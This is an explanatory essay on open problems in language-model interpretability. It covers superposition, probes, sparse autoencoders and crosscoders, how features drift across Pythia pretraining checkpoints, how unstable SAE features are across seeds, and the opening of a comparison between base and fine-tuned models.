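# Feature drift, translation between models and large-scale editing: open problems in interpretability

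## Features, directions and weights: what the three problems have in common

Interpretability research explains how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. For large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, the explanation is often a set of directions in the space of the model's internal numbers, such as one for text in French and another for requests that the model refuses. Researchers use these directions to detect what a model represents and to change what it does. However, each direction is specific to one set of weights, and the weights change when developers train a model further, replace it with another, or edit it to correct a fact. These changes give rise to the problems of feature drift, translation between models and large-scale editing.

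### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer are called activations, and they differ with every input.

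In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The result is a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and the stream does no processing of its own. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output.

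### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is a proposal about how the stream holds so much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it this way: each feature *i* has a direction *a*ᵢ, and when features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation is the sum

*h* = *x*₁*a*₁ + *x*₂*a*₂ + …

The feature itself may be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear.

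A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than *d* features by using directions that overlap. The 2022 paper demonstrates this in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When all the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. Superposition is worthwhile only when features are sparse, because sparse features are seldom active at the same time.

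The number of features a layer can store depends on how the model has to recover them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two vectors that people often conflate: the representation vector *a*ᵢ, which the activation *h* contains when feature *i* is present, and the probe vector *b*ᵢ, which recovers the feature's strength through the product *b*ᵢ·*h*. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Although these overlap heavily, the probe (1, −0.75) recovers "cat" perfectly, because its product with the "happy" vector is zero. Each probe has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can overlap one another. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough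 for linear recovery, and nearly that many are necessary. For fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer.

That describes what is possible. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides evidence from real models in four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper treats each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. Tens of thousands of tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, and the average squared overlap between rows is roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as the paper's toy model of superposition predicts. This is only indirect evidence that abstract concepts are in superposition in the middle layers, because the measurement concerns tokens at the output.

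The linear picture is a working hypothesis, and its strong form, that *all* features are directions, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect the counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form, that *some* features are directions, has a great deal of support, but no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature made a large difference in one of their cases, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. They also point out that a result for one model may not hold for a model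 with other training data or another architecture.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations *h* on labelled texts and fits a vector *w* so that *w*·*h* is high where the property is present. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that the model may not use it.

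Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations while the model runs, to push its output in a chosen direction. They often compute the vector by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting set.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds directions without labels. It turns each activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by those strengths. People, or other language models, work out afterwards what each direction responds to.

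A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) at once. It has one shared list of features, and each feature has a separate direction in each model, so a researcher can compare a feature's directions across models.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

All four tools express their results in the coordinates of one model's activations, and those coordinates are largely arbitrary. Suppose a layer produces activations *h*, which the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *M*, we can change the earlier weights so that they produce *Mh* and replace *W* with *WM*⁻¹. The next layer then computes *WM*⁻¹*Mh*, which equals *Wh*, so the activations change without affecting the model's output.

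Suppose a model has a two-dimensional activation space in which the first coordinate stands for "French" and the second for "question", and a text has the activation (3, 1). A neuron in the next layer with weights (2, −1) computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees sends any (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). The activation becomes (−1, 3), the neuron's weights become (1, 2), and the neuron still computes −1 + 6 = 5. But the French direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A probe that still reads the first coordinate now returns −1 instead of 3, although the model processes the text exactly as before.

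Real transformers complicate this a little because they rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. A rotation preserves length, so it can be applied before or after the rescaling with the same result. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the entire residual stream without changing the model's output, provided that the same rotation goes into the embedding, every layer and the output matrix. Some models also subtract the mean before rescaling, but one can first fold that step into the neighbouring weights. The theorem covers only rotations and reflections, because a stretch changes lengths. Inside an attention head, a wider range of changes is possible. The head compares a query vector with a key vector by their product, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows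 that in ordinary attention any invertible change to the queries cancels against a matching change to the keys. Models that encode position by rotating these vectors allow fewer such changes, but they still allow stretches.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter model. The loss changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates carried extreme values, which should not happen if no coordinate is special. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training therefore affects some coordinates differently from others, though the finished model does not depend on them.

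Probe vectors and representation vectors, such as steering vectors, change differently when they are carried from one space to another. Suppose the map *M* doubles the first coordinate, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), and that a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1). The probe returned 4 before the change, and must become (0.5, 1) to return 4 afterward. The steering vector must become (2, 1) to have the same effect as before. In general, a steering vector *v* becomes *Mv*, while a probe *w* becomes the inverse transpose of *M* applied to *w*. The two rules coincide under a rotation, which may be why the difference is easy to overlook. As Yao and colleagues observe, software stores both as lists of the same length, and researchers routinely compare them or use one as the other.

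Every rotated copy of a model has the same loss, so training does not favor one copy over another. Two models trained from different random starting points may not share coordinates, and nothing guarantees that a rotation, or any exact map, connects them. They may not even have the same width. A fine-tuned model starts in its parent's coordinates, which is a reason to expect its directions to stay close to the parent's for a while, but the loss does not penalize moving them.

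### MLP layers as a memory

Editing acts on the weights themselves, mostly those of the middle MLP layers, and a different picture helps there. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out the constant terms, one can write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(*h*) = σ(*k*₁·*h*) *v*₁ + σ(*k*₂·*h*) *v*₂ + …

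Here *k*ᵢ is neuron *i*'s row in the first matrix and *v*ᵢ is its column in the second. The layer can be read as a memory. Each key *k*ᵢ is a pattern, the product *k*ᵢ·*h* measures how well the input matches it, and a good match adds the value *v*ᵢ to the residual stream. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, some keys match the activation at "Tower", and their values raise the score of "Paris". Many current models multiply the match by a second, gating term, which complicates the keys but doesn't change the values.

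Editing a fact therefore means changing what the memory returns for a key. This picture also helps explain side effects. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to the Eiffel Tower and 0.3 to the Louvre. An edit that adds a vector *u* to the neuron's value shifts the layer's output by *u* for the Eiffel Tower and by 0.3*u* for the Louvre, even if the editor meant to change only the first. We would expect such overlap under superposition, and single neurons do commonly respond to several unrelated things. Reading the formula as a memory is useful, but it does not imply that each fact has its own slot.

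### One question in three settings

All three problems involve applying a description of one set of weights to another set and finding out how far it still holds. With drift, the second set is a later checkpoint of the same model. With translation, it belongs to a different model. With editing, it is the same model after a deliberate change, and the description covers everything the edit was supposed to leave alone.

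Some of the mismatch is only a change of coordinates, which the right map can undo, as rotating the probe did in the example above, but some is a real change in what the model represents, and no map can recover the lost information. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for networks that learn one task after another. If a feature's vector rotates but stays as distinct from the others as before, realigning whatever reads it restores the lost performance, but if the vector shrinks or moves closer to other features' vectors, later layers cannot make up for the loss. The evidence comes from a toy model and an image classifier, so it is safer to apply the paper's terms to language models than its findings.

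The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues describes problems that were unsolved even for a single fixed model. The field had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Sparse autoencoders lost a lot of what they were supposed to describe. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depended on its training data. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. Finally, the directions described activations, but the tools did not explain the mechanisms in the weights that produced them.

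The review's open problems also include predicting what a model will learn in training or fine-tuning, controlling its behaviour through its internals, and extending interpretability to more model families. Researchers had not agreed on a common set of networks to study. The review's criteria for a good candidate include a training process that others can repeat and several copies trained from different random seeds. Researchers would need these to tell whether a feature comes from the task or from one training run.

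## Tracking features through pretraining

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, partly meets these needs. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0, when the weights are random, to step 143,000. Each step is one update of the weights, on about 2 million tokens. Researchers have used these checkpoints in several studies of how features form during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

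An SAE's features are in arbitrary order, so entry 7 of an SAE trained on the checkpoint at step 1,000 doesn't correspond to entry 7 of one trained on the checkpoint at step 143,000. To measure feature drift, a researcher first has to decide which entries represent the same feature. This is difficult because a feature's direction, strength and the inputs it responds to can all change at once. In practice, a tracking method assumes that one of these stays roughly fixed and measures how the others change.

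### One crosscoder over many checkpoints

A crosscoder holds the inputs fixed. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one on 32 Pythia checkpoints together. They ran every checkpoint on the same text and recorded the activation *a*ₜ(*x*) of checkpoint *t* at token *x* in one layer. The encoder combines all 32 activations into a single list of feature strengths:

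*f*(*x*) = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ *a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*)

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix *E*ₜ, and σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

*â*ₜ(*x*) = *D*ₜ *f*(*x*) + *c*ₜ

Column *i* of *D*ₜ is *d*ₜᵢ, the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. Training minimizes the loss

*L*(*x*) = Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ₜᵢ‖)

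The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the list sparse by penalizing each feature's contribution at each checkpoint, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For Ω, Ge and colleagues use a hyperbolic tangent, which rises while contributions are small and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. They add an extra penalty for features that fire often.

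The length of *d*ₜᵢ, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly feature *i* is present at checkpoint *t*. Suppose a feature responds to names of magazines, and the model only starts representing them at step 5,000. When a magazine appears in the text, *f*ᵢ is, say, 2 for every checkpoint, because the checkpoints share the list. At step 500, adding 2*d*ₜᵢ would put something into the reconstruction that the activation doesn't contain, and would also increase the penalty. Training therefore shrinks *d*ₜᵢ at step 500 almost to zero.

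The penalty has to include the norm because otherwise the crosscoder could bring the penalty near zero, without changing the reconstruction, by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ₜᵢ long. With the norm included, doubling a feature's strengths and halving the lengths of all its directions changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Only the shape of a norm's curve over training is therefore meaningful, not its height, so Ge and colleagues rescale each curve to a maximum of 1.

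In the final version, a feature is active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there, its strength times its norm, exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a strength of 2, a feature with a norm of 0.1 contributes 0.2 and stays off, while one with a norm of 1 contributes 2 and is active. As a side effect, the norms of absent features stay small instead of reaching exactly zero.

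To test the norm as a measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at every checkpoint to predict whether each feature was active. Probe error was lower when the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The labels came from the crosscoder, so this confirms that the norm tracks how easily a linear probe can read a feature from the activations, but doesn't show that the crosscoder's features are the right ones.

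Sharing the list of features also limits what a crosscoder can show. If a feature came to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder could only represent this as one feature fading while another grew. Ge and colleagues argue that merging unrelated features would make the reconstruction worse, and they found that the crosscoder rarely split one feature into several. Such errors matter more in comparisons of base and chat models.

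### What forms when

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, some features already exist at step 0, when the network is random. They drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peak at various times after that.

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when hardly any of these later features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that during this period the model is learning how common each token and each pair of tokens is. Its predictions quickly come to match those frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible when predicting from those frequencies alone.

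Simple features tend to arise first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, arise mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when a language model rated the complexity of 100 features in Pythia-160M, the ratings correlated only moderately with when each feature peaked (*r* = 0.31).

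In Pythia-160M, feature directions change most around step 1,000. A feature's direction before that step is nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. It then rotates more slowly, and the final direction still clearly resembles the one just after step 1,000. The measurement covers features that form around that step, so the earlier directions belong to very short vectors and may be little more than noise. The slower rotation afterwards matters more to someone using a probe or a steering vector, because by then the features exist.

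Most features, once formed, last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This doesn't imply the same share of training time, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training.

A feature can be present without affecting the behaviour a researcher cares about, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) measured how features affect subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, chosen around jumps in accuracy or changes in the middle-layer activations. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000.

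Bayazit and colleagues estimated each feature's indirect effect at each checkpoint, which is how much setting the feature to zero would favour the wrong verb over the right one. They then calculated each checkpoint's share by dividing the effect's absolute value there by the sum of the absolute values over all the checkpoints. In a comparison of Pythia-1B at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" has shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its influence declines. A feature for plural nouns that denote people has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions has 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from features for particular tokens to more general grammatical ones. The shares don't show how large the effects are, so they are informative only for features that matter to the task at some checkpoint. For this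 reason, the analysis covers each checkpoint's ten most influential features.

### Matching separate autoencoders

A crosscoder needs activations from all the checkpoints at once, and the resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The alternative is to train an SAE on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Matching by direction would work badly around step 1,000, when feature directions change almost completely. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) match features by when they fire.

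For both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, they trained SAEs on four layers at each of seven checkpoints. For every pair of features from consecutive checkpoints, they computed the correlation *r* between the two features' activations over the same 20,000 tokens. They then used an assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and accepted a match only if *r* was at least 0.5.

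The total correlation matters because matching the most correlated pair first can leave the other features poorly matched. Suppose feature A correlates at 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D at the next checkpoint, while B correlates at 0.85 with C and 0.3 with D. Matching A with C first leaves B with D, for a total of 1.2. The B–D pair falls below the 0.5 threshold and is rejected, so B appears to have disappeared and D appears to be new. Matching A with D and B with C gives a total of 1.65, and both pairs pass the threshold.

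Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent features in the smaller model, out of about 2,400 that were active at the end of training, and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were present.

What these features respond to settles before their directions do. At step 1,000 their activations already correlate highly with those at the end of training, while their directions are close to random relative to the final ones. Part of this contrast follows from the method. Stecher and colleagues selected the features for stable activations and did not select for stable directions. Still, the later changes in direction are large enough to matter. When they put the step-1,000 directions back into the final SAEs, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and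 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than if they had removed the features altogether. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A rise of 0.9 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average.)

To find out how much the model depends on these features, they removed all of them at once in all four layers and compared the damage with that from removing each of two control groups of about the same size. One group contained features that had not persisted but were broad, meaning that they fire on most of the tokens where many narrower features fire. The other contained features at the bottom of this hierarchy, matched to the persistent ones by layer and firing rate.

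| Features removed | Pythia-160M: rise in loss, nats (95% interval) | Pythia-410M: rise in loss, nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features harms performance most in both models. In the smaller model, however, the intervals for persistent and other broad features overlap considerably. The two groups are clearly separated in the larger model, but removing the bottom features does more harm than removing the non-persistent broad ones, even though Stecher and colleagues included the bottom features as a near-zero baseline. The paper's 91-fold gap between persistent and bottom features applies only to the smaller model and comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

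The persistent features whose removal most increases the model's loss are the ones that people can't readily interpret. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 with unclear labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though the interval was wide (0.06 to 2.55). Many of these features respond to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the 32 with clearer labels raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the model depends on a stable core of meaningful concepts.

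Researchers also cannot reliably identify persistent features early in pretraining. A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80% of the time. But only four of its 37 top-ranked features persisted, about nine times the number expected by chance.

In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 because the activations collapsed into a small number of dimensions that the SAE could not represent. The drop does not show that the model lost those features, and the model's loss kept improving. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training barely changed the number of active features.

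### The output matrix develops too

Bayazit and colleagues date features by their effect on the model's output, and many studies of training date abilities in the same way. However, the output matrix is also learning. The score of token *v* is the product *h*·*w*ᵥ, where *h* is the final hidden state, the last activation before the output matrix, and *w*ᵥ is the token's row in that matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

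Δ*h*·*w*ᵥ + *h*·Δ*w*ᵥ + Δ*h*·Δ*w*ᵥ

so a better answer can come from the hidden state, from the output matrix or from both together.

Suppose the first coordinate of *h* is always 0, and the second is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), the product of this difference with *h* is always zero, and the model does no better than chance. A probe that reads the second coordinate is still right every time. Once the difference between the rows becomes (0, 1), the model also answers correctly, although the hidden state hasn't changed.

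In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder to track how the output matrix changes during pretraining. Its encoder, decoder and threshold are the same kind that Ge and colleagues used, but its input is a token's row at every checkpoint instead of an activation, so the method needs only the published weights and no text. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the features of the output matrix change most between steps 512 and 1,600. Probing the rows of Pythia-160M directly shows that they come to separate broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, over a similar period. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, the largest change also came early, between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

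By step 512, a probe on the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. He et al. also read these hidden states with the output matrices of other checkpoints, but accuracy stayed at chance even with the best intermediate matrix. A better output matrix would therefore not have been enough in this case, and the hidden states also had to change.

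Elsewhere the output matrix clearly lags behind the hidden states. In Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 matrix predicts the next token from step-256 hidden states better than the step-256 matrix does, by 1.50 nats. He et al. tested the cause by training models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. With a faster output matrix, the model's answers caught up with the probe sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They trained each model only once, and the output matrix makes up 42% of the parameters in these models, against about 10% in Pythia-1B.

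A date based on a model's outputs can therefore be too late, especially in the first 1–2% of training. This affects the early Pythia dates from Bayazit and colleagues, who compute a feature's effect from output probabilities at about steps 64, 512 and 2,000. A probe, however, can find information long before the model uses it, so its date is better read as the earliest possible one.

He and colleagues also found that a feature's apparent history depends on which checkpoints go into the dictionary. In their main analysis of Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

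### How much of the drift comes from the tool

Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint may share only about 40% of their features, so finding the same overlap between SAEs from different checkpoints doesn't show that the other 60% drifted or disappeared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. They matched features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features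 in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features have clear interpretations, so they are not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a training problem with many different solutions. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token increased the disagreement, while longer training reduced it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

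In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75% of the SAEs, but few features were near it. Most appeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The features in this smaller group fire less often and respond more often to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them does little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when one removes four times as many of them as of the stable features.

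The unstable features cover the same part of the activation space in different SAEs, even though the individual features don't recur. Each SAE divides that part up differently, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If such a feature disappears between checkpoints, it makes sense to check whether the new SAE still covers its direction before concluding that the model has lost anything.

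The SAE's settings also have a large effect. On Pythia-70M, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of features appeared in all three seeds when the SAE could use 64 features per token, 56% when it could use 128, and only 3% at 256. They could also predict a feature's stability fairly well from a single run. The best predictor was the density of similar directions around the feature, and contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Features matched by direction also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the two ways of matching largely agree within one checkpoint.

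Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstruct activations well after only 5 million tokens. At that point, only 2% of their features strictly matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Stecher and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64). They repeated the analysis with other seeds and with longer SAE training. Across seeds, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but a similar count does not establish that the same features recur.

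### Very large activations

The features that look most important can be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 5–11% of the top 50 features, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

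Delisle and Tan trace this to a few enormous values that many language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations along a single direction. An SAE that limits only the number of active features can represent that direction in many equally good ways. For example, it can rebuild the vector (12, 0, 0) from one feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 12, or from two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). The cosine similarity between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is only 0.36, so no feature in one pair has a match in the other.

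The example also shows why such features rank so high. Removing one of the pair leaves (6, 8, 0) or (6, −8, 0), which adds an error in a direction unrelated to the original vector. In four of the models, this lost cancellation accounted for 88–100% of the rise in loss.

The main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from every activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back afterwards. Penalizing the total strength of the active features also works, because in the example that total is 12 for the single feature and 20 for the pair.

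| Features compared across seeds | Correction | Shared before | Shared after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50, SAEs on affected models | Dominant direction removed | 4–39.5% | 73–99.5% |
| Top 50, crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B | Dominant direction removed | 3–4% | 83–93% |
| Top 50, SAE on GPT-2 | Penalty on total strength | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| Top 50, SAE on Gemma-2-2B (little affected) | Dominant direction removed | 87% | 93.5% |

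In an existing SAE, one can exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. The top 50 remaining features then recur across seeds at rates of 77.5–96%. The dictionary as a whole does not become much more reproducible, and its recurrence rate stays between 44% and 68%. Very large activations therefore explain why the most important features differ between seeds, but they don't explain why features differ between seeds in general.

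Another cause may be the SAE's design, which allows the direction that detects a feature to differ from the direction that writes it back. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the two are nearly at right angles for many features. Forcing their dot product to equal 1 made the directions more similar across seeds.

These results are relevant to the studies of Pythia, because Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle layer of the finished Pythia-160M and 96% in that of Pythia-6.9B. Ge and colleagues trained their main crosscoders on the same layers. Lost cancellation might also explain some of the cost that Stecher and colleagues found in features without a clear meaning. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because features of this kind rarely recur from one SAE to the next, whereas the persistent ones did recur.

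### Choosing a method and its controls

The choice of method depends mainly on what the researcher wants to track and what data are available. Much the same controls apply to every method.

1. For one known property with labelled examples, train a probe at each checkpoint. This avoids the problem of matching features altogether. To look for unknown features over a fixed set of checkpoints, use a crosscoder. If checkpoints arrive one at a time, or if the inputs that a feature responds to may change, train separate SAEs and match them by activation. If only the weights are available, a crosscoder on the output matrix can still show how the vocabulary develops.

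2. Space the checkpoints closely in early training, since in Pythia much of the change happens before step 2,000. Then repeat the analysis without the earliest ones, to see whether the features' histories depend on them.

3. At each checkpoint, measure how much of the variance lies along the largest direction. If one direction dominates, remove it before training, or exclude the features aligned with it from any ranking by importance. Report the reconstruction error for the rest of the space separately. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

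4. Check that the model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at each checkpoint. Where it doesn't, as in the last layer of Pythia-160M, disappearing features say nothing about the model.

5. Train at least two SAEs with different seeds on the *same* checkpoint and match them by the same rule as the checkpoints. Suppose they share 60% of their features, while SAEs from steps 10,000 and 40,000 share 45%. Of the 55% that fail to match across checkpoints, 40 points would be missing without any drift. Only the other 15 points, a quarter of what the method can recover at all, are evidence of change in the model. For a crosscoder, repeat the whole fit with other seeds and check that the result survives. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to the Pythia output matrices, and 20 of them put the largest change in the same period.

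6. Before calling a feature important, remove it together with others of its kind and compare the cost with that of equally many features that fire equally often. To date an ability, give both the step at which a probe can first read the information and the step at which the model's own output first reflects it.

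## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained (base) model before releasing it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions in a chat or reason at length. Comparing the two versions is easier than tracking a whole pretraining run, because the tuned model starts in the base model's coordinates and an SAE for the base model often already exists. It is still hard to tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or only strengthened, weakened or repurposed an existing one.

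### Running the old dictionary on the new model

The simplest method is to freeze the base model's SAE and run it on both models' activations for the same text. Since the text and the SAE stay the same, any difference in the SAE's output comes from the change in the model. A researcher can then compare how well the SAE reconstructs each model's activations and which features are active.

In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and an SAE trained on web text. The SAE has 65,536 features, about eight of which are active per token. On maths solutions, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction was 0.957 before training and 0.932 or 0.940 afterwards, depending on the training algorithm.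 On code, it fell from 0.952 to 0.945 or 0.949. Of the 1,000 features that fired most often before training, 94.3–97.1% were still among the 1,000 most frequent afterwards.

The fall in cosine similarity from 0.957 to 0.932 is a larger loss of reconstruction quality than it looks. A reconstruction of the best possible length misses a share of 1 − cos² of the activation's squared length, so the missed share rises from about 8% to 13%. The training method, SAEPO, may also have favoured the SAE, because it uses the SAE's features to decide which tokens of an answer get credit. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on models trained without SAEPO.

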